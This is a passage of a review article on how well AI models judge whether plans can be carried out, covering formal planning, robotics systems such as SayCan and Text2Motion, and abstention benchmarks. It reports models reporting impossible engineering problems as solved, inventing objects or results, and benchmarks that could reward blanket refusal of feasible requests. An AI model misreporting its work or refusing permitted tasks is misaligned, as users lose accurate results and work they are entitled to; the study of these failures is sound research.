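# How well AI models judge whether a plan can be carried out

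## What does it mean to judge that a plan is feasible?

A plan is feasible if a given agent, with given tools, time and money, could carry it out and reach its goal. Judging feasibility means deciding this before anyone acts. Language models, AI systems that take in and produce text, now make some of these judgments. They write instructions for robots, split software jobs into steps, propose experiments and draft business plans. In some systems, a second model reviews the first one's proposals. Vision-language models (VLMs) also take in images, so they can plan from a photograph of a kitchen or a workbench.

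Researchers in robotics, automated planning (the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions), software agents, and forecasting have gathered evidence on whether AI models can tell a workable plan from an unworkable one. They don't all mean the same thing by "feasible", so a plan that has nothing to do with AI is a useful first example.

### Four questions about a piano

Suppose two people want to move an upright piano from the hall to an upstairs bedroom. They plan to strap it to a dolly, wheel it to the stairs, carry it up, turn it on the landing and roll it into the bedroom. Someone could doubt any of four things about this plan.

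Someone judging a plan to move a piano may doubt whether the movers can perform each step when its turn comes. They cannot wheel the piano to the stairs while a bookcase blocks the hall. Planning researchers call a requirement such as a clear hall a precondition, and they call a plan executable if every action's preconditions hold when it is performed. Another doubt is whether the steps achieve the goal, since the movers could complete every step and still leave the piano on the landing. A broader doubt is whether any plan would work. If the stairwell is too tight, the movers might still take out a window and hire a crane, but if no opening in the house is large enough, no reordering of the steps will help. A final doubt is whether these particular movers can carry out the plan with one dolly, one free afternoon and a piano that weighs 250 kilograms. A removal firm could succeed with the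 same plan where they would fail.

Formal planning has exact definitions for all of this except the last part. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task by its possible states, its actions, a starting state *s*₀, a set of goal states *G*, and a function γ, where γ(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from doing action *a* in state *s*. If *s* does not meet the preconditions of *a*, γ(*s*, *a*) is undefined and the action is not applicable. A plan is executable if, starting from *s*₀, each action is applicable in the state reached by the actions before it. It is valid if it also ends in a state in *G*. A task is solvable if it has a valid plan.

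When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small, older Google model, for plans on 40 solvable tasks, 45% of its plans were executable but only 25% were valid, meaning that they also reached the goal. The strongest set-up in the same experiment had a much smaller gap, with 80% of its plans executable and 77.5% valid. Almost all of its failures came from actions whose preconditions were not met.

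Moving a piano is a standard example in robotics. *Planning Algorithms* (LaValle, 2006) describes the Piano Mover's Problem, in which an algorithm receives precise computer models of a house and a piano and must find a way to move the piano from one room to another without hitting anything. Researchers usually ignore forces and momentum and look only for a sequence of shifts and rotations. An algorithm can therefore return a correct path that is useless to two people who cannot lift the piano. LaValle defines a plan as feasible if it reaches a goal state, regardless of efficiency, and treats optimality as a further requirement (in the passage headed *A criterion*).

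### Feasible for whom, and how likely?

Political philosophers have argued about feasibility for longer than AI researchers have, because they often dismiss one another's proposals as infeasible. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, holds that claims about feasibility are incomplete until they specify an agent, a time and a place. For example, if a vineyard's grapes will soon rot, a fruit-pickers' union in the neighbourhood can bring in the harvest, but a single picker cannot. Time matters because agents can acquire abilities, as when someone who speaks no Portuguese today enrols in a class to learn it. If the nearest capable union is several countries away, Lawford-Smith still counts the harvest as feasible, though perhaps not worth the airfare. For a plan with a fixed budget, however, the airfare may determine whether the plan can be carried out.

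Whether a task is feasible for a software agent also depends on the tools it has. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made solvable tasks infeasible by removing tools that every successful run had used. For example, a request to pay a bill becomes infeasible when the payment tool is removed, even though the request and the model stay the same.

Definitions of feasibility differ, however. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) defines feasibility by the task and its environment alone, while success also depends on the agent's skill. A weak agent can therefore fail at a feasible task. An agent that predicts "I will probably fail" may be right about its own chances but wrong about whether the task is feasible, so studies of self-prediction and studies of missing tools measure slightly different judgments.

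In a formal puzzle, a plan is either feasible or not. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) gives the example of a student who must print an admission card before an exam. The shop opens at 8:00, printing takes 10 minutes and the journey takes 25, so she arrives at 8:35 at the earliest. The plan works if the gate closes at 8:45, but no plan works if it closes at 8:30.

Nobody can list everything that has to go right in building a railway or running a clinical trial, so a judge can only estimate the probability of success. Lawford-Smith argues that a strict yes-or-no test is close to useless in politics, since it cannot rank options that differ greatly in their chances. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, illustrates why possibility is too weak a test with an amateur who could, by extraordinary luck, repair a heart in open-heart surgery. Nobody would call that feasible during a heart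 attack at home. Stemplowska quotes the philosophers Brennan and Southwood, who define feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying", and assumes a threshold of 50% for convenience while leaving the exact figure open.

Under the condition about trying, unwillingness alone does not make an act infeasible. A lecturer who would never dance like a chicken in front of students could still do it. Similarly, a model that declines a task has not shown that the task was infeasible. But the condition can also make things look too easy. If everyone on Earth tried to touch their nose next Tuesday, nearly all would succeed, yet Stemplowska finds it odd to call that collective act feasible. For a plan that needs many people to cooperate, getting them to try may be most of the difficulty.

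### Producing, judging and acting

Writing a feasible plan, judging whether a given plan or task is feasible, and acting on that judgment by stopping or asking a question are three separate abilities. Researchers use the term "abstention" for cases where a model declines to act, or asks a question, because it cannot or should not carry out an instruction as given. A single success rate combines all three abilities, but experiments that measure them separately show that they can differ widely.

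A model that recognizes an impossible design when asked directly may still accept it when asked for a full solution. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, generated steel beams with loads at known distances above or below the point of collapse, and spinning disks with speeds above or below the point of bursting. They gave Opus 5, an Anthropic model, 40 impossible designs and 40 possible ones. When asked only whether the load or speed could be reached, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the possible ones. When asked for a full set of engineering quantities, with the option of answering "cannot solve", it accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs. In 10 of those 21 replies, it wrote that the load or speed exceeded the limit but still reported the problem as solved. The two requests were separate calls,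 so the correct rejections do not show what the model had recognized while working on the full answers. The newer Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in their full answers in the main experiments.

Agents show a similar gap when they carry out tasks. Chen and colleagues gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 64 command-line tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84.4%), but in only 26 (40.6%) it also stopped on its own, for the right reason and without inventing a result. The lower figure counts only tasks that met all of these conditions, so not all of the gap is a failure to stop.

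The prompt can also hint at the answer, since asking "is this feasible?" already suggests that the answer may be no. *Recognizing Limits* (2024) reports that advanced models of the time could separate feasible from infeasible tasks when given a detailed prompt, but did worse when users gave little guidance.

Skill at producing plans also differs from skill at judging feasibility. On the planning problems of Masud and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model using step-by-step reasoning, found the correct plan for 91.6% of easy feasible problems but only 59.6% of hard ones. Its recognition of infeasible problems fell much less, from 96.0% to 90.3%. Models also do not always follow the plans they write. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on stand-ins for real laboratories, had models write a plan before each run. Decisions that the plan stated in full earned 87% of their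 maximum score during the run, but decisions that it never mentioned still earned 62%, so someone grading only the written plan would have misjudged many of them.

### How to score a judge

False acceptance means judging an infeasible plan or task to be feasible, and false rejection means judging a feasible one to be infeasible. The rates of these two errors can be very different. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested systems using models that are now old. Across all the set-ups, the systems recognised that the task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks, a false acceptance rate of 91%. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts.

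Many judges give a score or a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so their error rates depend on where the user sets the cut-off. Discrimination describes how well the scores separate successes from failures, whatever the cut-off. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen feasible plan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen infeasible one (a tie counts as half). A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In tests by Chen and colleagues, before any tuning of the software around the model, GPT-5.5's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.89 on command-line tasks but only 0.63 on retail customer service.

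AUROC can also show that a test is flawed. Yang and Wang checked how well the stated load or speed alone, without any mechanics, predicted which designs were impossible. It barely predicted this in the new problems (AUROC 0.48 to 0.57). In the item pairs from their earlier study, the AUROC was 0.94 to 1.00, so a model could have passed that test without calculating anything.

Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the plans to which a well-calibrated judge gives 70%, about 70 in 100 succeed. A judge can be well calibrated without any discrimination. If half of all plans succeed and the judge says 50% every time, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5. A judge that gives 99% to every plan that succeeds and 98% to every plan that fails discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, since none of the plans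 it rates at 98% succeed.

How far to trust a plan that the judge has passed also depends on the base rate, here the share of all proposals that are infeasible. Suppose a judge with a 25% false acceptance rate and a 5% false rejection rate reviews 1,000 proposals.

| | 20% infeasible | 80% infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible plans passed | 760 of 800 | 190 of 200 |
| Infeasible plans passed | 50 of 200 | 200 of 800 |
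| Share of passed plans that fail | about 6% | about 51% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 91% | 79% |
| Correct verdicts if the judge always says "infeasible" | 20% | 80% |

The judge has the same error rates in both columns, but its approval is much weaker evidence of feasibility in the second. If *q* is the infeasible share, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the share of passed plans that fail is *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)). The judge's rejections are more reliable in the second column, where only 10 of the 610 rejected plans were feasible, compared with 40 of 190 in the first. The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same when the mix changes, which they may not if the new proposals are also harder to judge.

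The bottom row of the table shows how accuracy scores can mislead. When 80% of cases are infeasible, a judge that always answers "infeasible" scores higher than the one that assesses each case. Published results show the same effect. In the 1,000 problems of Masud and colleagues, 25.6% are infeasible, so always answering "infeasible" scores 25.6%. Seven of the 11 model configurations scored lower than that, while the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 98.7%. When the researchers trained a small model on correct answers, its score on unseen problems rose from 2.4% to 27.1%, but it had mostly learned to answer "infeasible". After training, it gave that answer 90.9% of the time, and its rate of correct plans rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%.

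An agent that always stopped would get a perfect score of zero on Cheng and colleagues' false continue rate, because that measure covers only infeasible tasks. They therefore also report a combined score that gives credit for stopping on an infeasible task or completing a feasible one.

### What the verdicts are checked against

Measuring an error rate requires knowing the right answers. In robotics the answer often comes from a simulator, which runs the plan in a model of the physical world. The result is only as reliable as that model. If the model included shapes but not weights, the piano plan would succeed in simulation. Formal planning relies on a checker, a program that steps through the plan and tests every precondition. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used an established one called VAL. Its verdicts are exact within the formal description, but it cannot detect what the description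 leaves out. Yang and Wang encountered a version of this problem. Two independently written solvers gave the same collapse load for each beam almost to the last digit, but both relied on a rule about the middle support that the original problem text did not state.

For tasks described in ordinary language, the standard for feasibility is usually human judgment. Cheng and colleagues had two people check 283 of the tasks that their method was meant to make infeasible, and the checkers confirmed that 94.7% were. In 8 of the 15 exceptions, a remaining tool could do the job of the missing one. A model that judged every task in that sample correctly would appear to accept about 5% of infeasible tasks, so differences of a few percentage points between good models mean little.

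Checking forecasts about research and business requires waiting for real outcomes. These are the most convincing standard but also the noisiest, because a sound plan can fail through bad luck or poor execution, and one failure is almost no evidence about whether a forecast of a 70% chance of success was right. Outcomes are also incomplete, because a rejected plan is usually never carried out, so nobody finds out whether the rejection was a mistake.

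## Can models tell what a robot can and cannot do?

Data on whether plans succeed is scarce for research projects and new businesses, but robots can produce a lot of it. A robot can try to pick up a sponge many times while people record which attempts work, and engineers can use those records to train a program to predict whether the next attempt will succeed. Such a program learns affordances, which are the actions that an object or scene makes possible for a particular body. For example, lifting a cup is an affordance for a robot arm with a gripper, but not for a robot vacuum cleaner.

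An affordance depends on both the robot's body and the scene, so a description of the task is seldom enough to judge it. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that one arm may be unable to make a motion that is easy for another. They also note that a photograph can show an object's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain. Sometimes the robot has to push the object slightly to find out.

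### Usefulness times the chance of success

A language model given no information about the robot tends to give advice fit for a person. If someone asks a kitchen robot for help with a spilled drink, the model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the room has none or the robot cannot use one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by dividing the decision between two models. Its system, SayCan, gives a one-armed mobile robot a fixed list of short skills, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table".

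PaLM, a Google language model of the time, scores how useful each skill would be by computing how probable the skill's description is as the next step in a reply to the user's request. A second model, called a value function, uses the camera image to estimate how likely the skill is to succeed from the current state. Ahn and colleagues trained the value function by reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and receives rewards. An attempt earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. Raters watched videos of the attempts, and an attempt counted as a success if two out of three raters judged it successful.

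The robot then performs the skill with the highest value of

*p*(the skill succeeds | current state) × *p*(the skill is the right next step | instruction).

The product assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress, and that one that succeeds makes progress only if it was the right one to choose. After each skill, SayCan adds it to the text of the plan and scores the whole list of skills again, until "done" gets the highest score.

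Suppose the user says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while no sponge is in view. With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up the sponge. That skill ranks lower because the robot cannot do it yet, so the robot goes to find a sponge. Once a sponge is in front of the camera, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and the same skill would easily rank first.

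Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters approved the chosen sequence of skills for 84% of them, and the robot carried out 74%. Without the value function, raters approved 67% of the plans. The drop was much larger, from 64% to 18%, for 11 instructions whose correct plan depended on the state of the robot and the room, such as whether the robot was already holding the can it had to put down.

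The value function caused 35% of all errors, and the language model caused the rest. The language model often ended long tasks too early, for instance after fetching one of two objects. When the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them.

SayCan is therefore weak evidence that language models can judge what is possible, because a separate model, not PaLM, made that judgment. That model could judge only the skills it had been trained on.

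### Why a sequence needs its own check

A plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is likely to succeed. If each step has a 0.9 chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, a four-step plan has a 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, chance of success, and a ten-step plan has about 0.35. SayCan scores only the next skill, so it cannot detect when a long plan is unlikely to succeed.

It also cannot detect that the way a robot performs one step may spoil a later one. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that must pick up a hook, use it to pull an out-of-reach blue box closer, then pick up the box and place it on a rack. Many grasps will lift the hook, but some leave too little of it free to reach the box.

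Suppose a grasp near the middle of the hook has a 0.95 chance of lifting it, but then only a 0.30 chance of pulling the box. A grasp near the end has a 0.85 chance of lifting the hook and then a 0.90 chance of pulling the box. A robot that considers one step at a time will choose the middle grasp, which gives it a 0.285 chance of completing both steps, compared with 0.765 for the end grasp.

Text2Motion avoids this by scoring the sequence as a whole. The language model proposes the skills, and a planner then looks for the settings of each skill, such as where to grasp and how far to pull, that give the highest expected value of

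*Q*₁(*s*₁, *a*₁) × *Q*₂(*s*₂, *a*₂) × … × *Q*ₕ(*s*ₕ, *a*ₕ).

Here *h* is the number of steps, and *Q*ₜ is the learned probability that step *t* succeeds in state *s*ₜ with settings *a*ₜ. The robot can observe only the starting state *s*₁, so learned models of how objects move predict the later states. The language model also translates the request into goal conditions, such as "the blue box is on the rack", and the robot acts only if the predicted states meet them. Text2Motion checks whether a plan can be carried out and whether it reaches the goal, but both checks rely on predictions, and the second also relies on the language model's translation of the request.

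Learned success scores can be badly wrong in situations absent from training. For example, a value function may give a high score to placing a dish on the table when the robot is not holding one. Lin and colleagues therefore trained several copies of each value function and rejected any plan containing a step to which the copies gave widely different scores.

In tests on six tabletop tasks, each with ten arrangements of the objects, Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time. Versions of SayCan and Inner Monologue, which both choose one step at a time, succeeded 13% of the time. On long tasks, these versions completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but never finished more than 20% of the tasks, so measuring only progress would have greatly overstated their performance.

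The experiment also gives a hint about how well the language models (OpenAI models from before GPT-4) could judge what the robot could do. In three of the tasks, the text description of the scene did not show whether the robot needed the hook. The language model could hardly have known what was within reach, since nobody had given it the distances. When the researchers asked for complete plans and checked them afterwards, the system failed to find an acceptable plan in 80% of attempts. When they checked each candidate step while building the plan, the system found an acceptable plan in more than 90% of attempts, though it still solved only 40% to 60% of these tasks.

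### Asking a vision-language model directly

SayCan and Text2Motion both need a trained estimate of success for every skill. A general VLM might make these estimates unnecessary if it could tell from a photograph that the robot cannot carry out an instruction. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called RoboAbstention to test this. It contains 1,250 images from five robotics datasets and 6,069 instructions, and the correct response to every instruction is to abstain.

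The researchers generated the instructions in three steps. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, made a structured list of the objects in each image, with their sizes, states and locations, and added some objects that were not in the image. The researchers then applied fixed rules to the list to find problems, such as an object too large for a container. Finally, they used templates to turn each problem into an instruction. The table gives the eight categories and the share of instructions on which three of the models abstained. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 is a Google model made for planning robot actions.

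| Category and example | Instructions | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object: hand over a rubber duck when there is none | 1,250 | 10.4% | 75.2% | 31.7% |
| Ambiguous object: move "the" block when there are several | 420 | 0.0% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Subjective request: hand over the user's favourite drink | 242 | 16.9% | 31.8% | 60.3% |
| Underspecified request: "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 19.3% | 20.5% | 2.6% |
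| Physical infeasibility: put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 2.0% | 26.0% | 6.0% |
| Missing capability: say whether an orange smells bad | 1,067 | 8.5% | 44.8% | 19.6% |
| Contradiction: hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 29.0% | 36.3% | 16.6% |
| False premise: turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 3.6% | 28.5% | 7.0% |
| All | 6,069 | 12.9% | 39.0% | 16.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall abstention rate of the six main models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 26.4% of the instructions, Llama 4 Maverick on 18.8% and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. GPT-5.4 Mini classified the replies as "act" or "abstain", and its labels matched human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200 replies.

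Larger models did no better. GPT-5.4 abstained on 12.9% of the instructions, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini on 14.2% and the smallest version, Nano, on 12.5%. More reasoning lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's rate overall, which was 14.2% with reasoning off, 14.8% at the low setting, 11.6% at medium and 9.8% at high. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may help a model construct a workaround instead of recognizing that no valid action exists.

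The breakdown by category complicates that explanation. Most of the fall in abstention came from missing objects, from 12.7% with no reasoning to 4.6% at the high setting, and from underspecified requests, from 17.7% to 5.1%. On physical infeasibility, abstentions rose from 0 to 4 out of 50. That increase is too small to show that reasoning helps with physical limits, but it gives no evidence of harm.

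### How much a prompt can change

The standard prompt described the model as a robot that could see, move around and handle objects. It asked what the robot would do to complete the task, called for concise and "action-oriented" replies, and contained nothing about declining. The researchers then tried other prompts on 1,000 of the instructions:

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
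|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| With a policy on when to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| With examples of abstaining | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| With both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

Adding a few lines to the prompt had far more effect than using a larger model or more reasoning. The low scores under the standard prompt therefore largely reflect how the models interpreted the task, not only an inability to notice the problems.

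The table does not isolate the effect of examples, because the prompt with examples also told the model that it could abstain. The written policy also came close to giving the model the answers, because it listed the categories the researchers had used to build the test, including missing objects, ambiguous references, private preferences, false premises and contradictions. A household robot would meet problems that nobody had thought to list.

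A more serious problem is that RoboAbstention has no feasible instructions, so a robot that refused every instruction would score 100%. The researchers tested the new prompts on instructions from the same set. The only feasible request is an example inside a prompt, about picking up a blue sponge. They don't report testing how often the prompts make a model refuse ordinary requests. The rise to 93.6% could therefore come from better judgment, indiscriminate refusal, or both.

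### What RoboAbstention says about feasibility

Only 50 of the 6,069 instructions (0.8%) are strictly about physical infeasibility, and all 50 ask the robot to put something into a container that is too small for it. The six main models abstained in 28 of their 300 attempts at these instructions (about 9%). That is a poor result, but it is based on only one kind of mistake and five sentence templates.

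Of the other instructions, 1,908 (almost a third of the set) are ambiguous, subjective or underspecified, and are feasible once someone answers a question. Another 957 have a false premise because the goal already holds, so the robot has nothing to do. The remaining categories are closer to what engineers mean by feasibility. In one example, the robot is asked to hand over a duck that does not exist. In another, it lacks the sense of smell that the task requires, much as a software agent might lack a tool it needs.

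Errors in the scene descriptions can also spread to the labels, as the researchers acknowledge. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 overlooked an object or misjudged its size, the error passed into the instruction and its label. Claude was also one of the models tested, so it was graded partly against its own perception of the scenes.

Some replies that count as failures are arguably sensible. Although the prompt described a robot that could move around, GPT-5.4 lost credit in 287 cases because it proposed to look for the missing object and then pick it up. In another 137 cases it suggested an indirect method that some users would be happy with, such as using a cloth to push a cup that the robot was not supposed to touch.

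Other failures are much harder to excuse. In 430 cases GPT-5.4 invented an object, such as a red card beside a box, and described picking it up. Under the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on three quarters of the instructions about missing objects, while GPT-5.4 abstained on one tenth. RoboAbstention is good evidence that, unless told otherwise, VLMs will often act on instructions they should question, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can judge what a robot can physically do.

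### Searching for something that isn't there

Testing for false rejections requires feasible cases that closely resemble the infeasible ones. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such pairs in *VLN-NF* for robots that navigate through scans of real buildings. They started with instructions to find an object in a particular room. A language model then replaced the object in each instruction with a plausible one that the room did not contain, and an object detector checked every view of the room to confirm its absence. When the researchers checked 5% of the pairs by hand, they found errors in fewer than 2%.

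The main test has 718 pairs from ten buildings that the agents had not seen in training. An agent has to reach the right room, search it and report whether the object is there. An agent that always answered "not found" would be right half the time.

The best agent used a trained navigator to reach the room and GPT-4o to direct the search inside. It reached the right room in 62.6% of episodes and also gave the right answer in 41.4%, which is about two thirds of the episodes in which it reached the room. An agent that used Gemini 2.0 Flash throughout reached the room in 39.4% of episodes and also answered correctly in 22.0%, a little over half of those. These models are old, and the difficulty of the navigation hides some of whatever judgment they had.

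An agent can also be right for a bad reason, by glancing into the room and giving up. Su and colleagues therefore designed a score that depends on the search as well as the answer. An episode scores zero unless the agent reaches the room and answers correctly. Otherwise its score is

*C* × min(*p*/*ℓ*, *ℓ*/*p*),

where *C* is the share of the room's objects that came into view, *p* is the distance that the agent travelled while searching and *ℓ* is the length of a reference search. For example, an agent that saw 80% of the objects but travelled twice as far as necessary would score 0.4. The score punishes a search that stops early as well as one that wanders.

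The best agent had the highest average, only 6.1%, when it used the older GPT-3.5. The GPT-4o version gave more correct answers but searched more than twice as far, so it scored 5.6%. The GPT-4o version would probably still be better for a user who mainly wants to know whether the plate is in the kitchen.

The GPT-3.5 version sometimes reported "not found" when the object was present. In 55.7% of these false rejections, the agent had failed to reach the right room. Another 31.0% came from trouble recognizing the object, and 13.3% from poor control of the search. Most of the errors therefore had little to do with how the model weighed the evidence.

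### Training a model to recognize a blocked path

A missing object is only one possible obstacle. In *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers*, Jiang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to move a gripper around a flat workspace and flag impossible tasks. ("VLA" stands for vision-language-action, a type of model that turns images and instructions into robot movements.) The text-only models received the scene as a grid of characters, 96 wide and 54 high, and the vision-language models received it as an image of the same low resolution.

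A model could declare a task unreachable for any of three reasons. "Blocked" meant that obstacles cut off every path. "Narrow" meant that a path existed for a single point but the real gripper was too wide for it. "Undefined" meant that the instruction referred to something absent, such as a red target in a scene without one. The "narrow" label depends on the robot, because a gap that is too small for one gripper may be wide enough for another.

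The strongest part of the experiment is how the researchers made the scenes. They started with a feasible scene, computed a path through it and placed a barrier across the path to make a blocked version. They made a cluttered but feasible version by removing the barrier and keeping the other new obstacles. For a narrow version, they opened a gap in the barrier that was too small for the gripper. A model therefore could not do well just by treating clutter as a sign of impossibility. The correct labels also came from geometry instead of from another model's description.

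The models trained on examples from a conventional path planner, which then corrected their own attempts over 20 further rounds. Afterwards, the text-only Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, recognized 94.9% to 97.8% of the unreachable tasks and wrongly rejected 5.4% to 6.4% of the reachable ones. Llama-3.2-1B recognized a similar share of the unreachable tasks, 97.0%, but wrongly rejected 12.8% of the reachable ones. The text version of Gemma 3 4B wrongly rejected 17.4% of the reachable tasks and completed only 1.2%.

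Judging whether a task was possible was easier than completing it. Qwen3-14B rejected 6.2% of the reachable tasks but completed only 81.2% of them, and most of its other failures were collisions with obstacles. When it said a path existed, it was usually right, even if it could not follow the path.

The results show that a fairly small language model can learn to judge feasibility from many feasible and infeasible examples with exact labels, but not that a general VLM can do so unaided. The workspace was two-dimensional and held a few coloured shapes, and the same generator produced the training and test scenes. Jiang and colleagues also demonstrated their controllers on a real arm, but did not measure how often the controllers recognized an impossible task there.

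### Household photographs

Photographs of real homes show clutter that a flat workspace lacks. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei, 2026) contains 258 Persian instructions for 230 photographs of homes and offices. For each instruction, a model has to write a plan or explain why nobody could carry it out. Thirteen instructions are infeasible and 23 are ambiguous, including one that is both. The rest are ordinary requests, so a model that refuses too often will lose points.

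The test portion has 99 instructions, five of which are infeasible. The researchers examined the 12 lowest-scoring plans from their best set-up with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Three of the 12 overlooked a physical limit, such as a storage box too small for all the listed items or a bag too small for a laptop, and two rejected a feasible request. The model therefore missed at least three of the five infeasible instructions and wrongly rejected at least two of the 94 feasible ones. These numbers are too small to give reliable error rates, but like the results on RoboAbstention's 50 container problems, they suggest that models are too quick to judge that things will fit.

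In one of the false rejections, the request was ambiguous. The system asked which of two objects the user meant, but a second model standing in for the user could not answer. After three rounds of questions, the planner declared the task infeasible. A real user would presumably have known the answer.

Newer models did better on at least one example, in which a user asked for jam in a red bowl but the photograph showed the bowl upside down. Gemma 3 27B planned to pour the jam without turning the bowl over. Household plans often miss this kind of unstated requirement. Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both planned to turn the bowl the right way up first. Pourasghari and colleagues report that stronger models narrowed the gap on physical limits but did not close it.

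That improvement is a reason to be cautious about low scores from older systems. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected every impossible beam and disk in Yang and Wang's main experiments, but neither Yeke and colleagues nor Pourasghari and colleagues tested them. Their success is only modest evidence that they would correctly judge a photograph of a bag and a laptop, because the photograph doesn't come with the loads and dimensions that an engineering problem states in its text.

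Measurements alone may not be enough either. *ManiTaskGen* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o images of a scene and information about its objects, then asked it to propose tasks for a robot that could move things. People judged as valid only 29.4% of its specific tasks, such as moving an object from one place to another, and 21.1% of its broader ones, such as clearing a table. The paper's own system first mapped every object and free space, then listed the moves for which the object would fit. People judged 94.0% of its specific tasks valid.

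For broader tasks, the system filled in templates based on human-written instructions and asked three VLMs to vote on whether a robot could carry out each result. The valid share was 86.5%. The templates contributed to this result, so the figure does not measure how well the VLMs judged feasibility.

### Knowing the part, or only its name

A robot facing a cupboard has to work out which part to use, where that part is and what to do with it. A model can fail at any of these, and a single accuracy score does not show which. An earlier evaluation had found that eight VLMs chose the right action 32 to 63 percentage points more often when the prompt named the relevant part. To find out why, Sattigeri (2026), in *GroundBench*, tried to separate the three kinds of failure by changing what the prompt revealed.

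The main test used 19 objects with moving parts such as doors, drawers and buttons. Sattigeri had checked the correct action for each one, for example pushing a button or pulling a door. Always choosing the most common action would be correct for 10 of the 19 objects (53%). The table shows how often three OpenAI models chose the correct action when the prompt gave the type of object and some further information.

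| Further information in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 42% |
| Where the part is | 26% | 26% | 53% |
| What the part is called | 74% | 68% | 68% |
| Both | 84% | 68% | 89% |
| Both, plus the type of joint and its direction of motion | 68% | 53% | 79% |

Even when told where the part was, none of the three models did better than always giving the same answer. They had read the location, since most repeated it almost exactly in their replies, but they could not turn it into the right action. When told the part's name, all three rose above 53%.

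The name may have helped because every part of a given type in this set required the same action, so a model could match "door" to "pull" without looking at the picture. Sattigeri tested this by removing the images. When the prompt named the part, GPT-5 got 13 of the 19 objects right with the image and 17 without it. When the prompt gave both name and location, GPT-4o mini fell from 16 correct with the image to 9 without it. GPT-4o mini seems to have used the picture, although Sattigeri ran each prompt only once and chance may explain part of the change.

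The study used only 19 objects, and the locations of 12 of the parts were approximate. Oddly, true information about the joint made the results worse, and Sattigeri doesn't explain why. Still, the no-image test is a useful warning for anyone evaluating a robot planner. If the instruction already implies the usual action, a model may score well just by predicting what people normally do with doors.

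Another experiment kept the image but asked about a different part of the object that needed a different action. GPT-5 gave the right action in 86% of 74 cases. It failed all nine cases in which the original part had to be pushed and the new one had to be lifted, and in five of them it answered "push".

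## Do models notice physical requirements that nobody states?

In most of the robot tests, the instruction or the picture showed what stood in the way, but everyday advice often depends on facts that nobody mentions. In February 2026, a question of this kind spread across social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They have to drive, because walking would leave the car behind.

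All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk*. Opper AI then asked 53 models the same question several times each, and only five answered correctly every time.

### A short distance outweighs the requirement

To find out why models get this wrong, Li and colleagues tested seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download). They used six phrasings each of the car wash question and two similar questions, about filling a car's tank and replacing a flat tyre. Six models preferred walking in every version of the car wash question and got only 9 of 108 prompts right across all three questions. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

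The researchers could compute exactly how probable each answer was, so they gave each prompt a score:

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive).

A positive score means that "walk" is more probable than "drive", and a score of 4.9 means it is about 134 times as probable. The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

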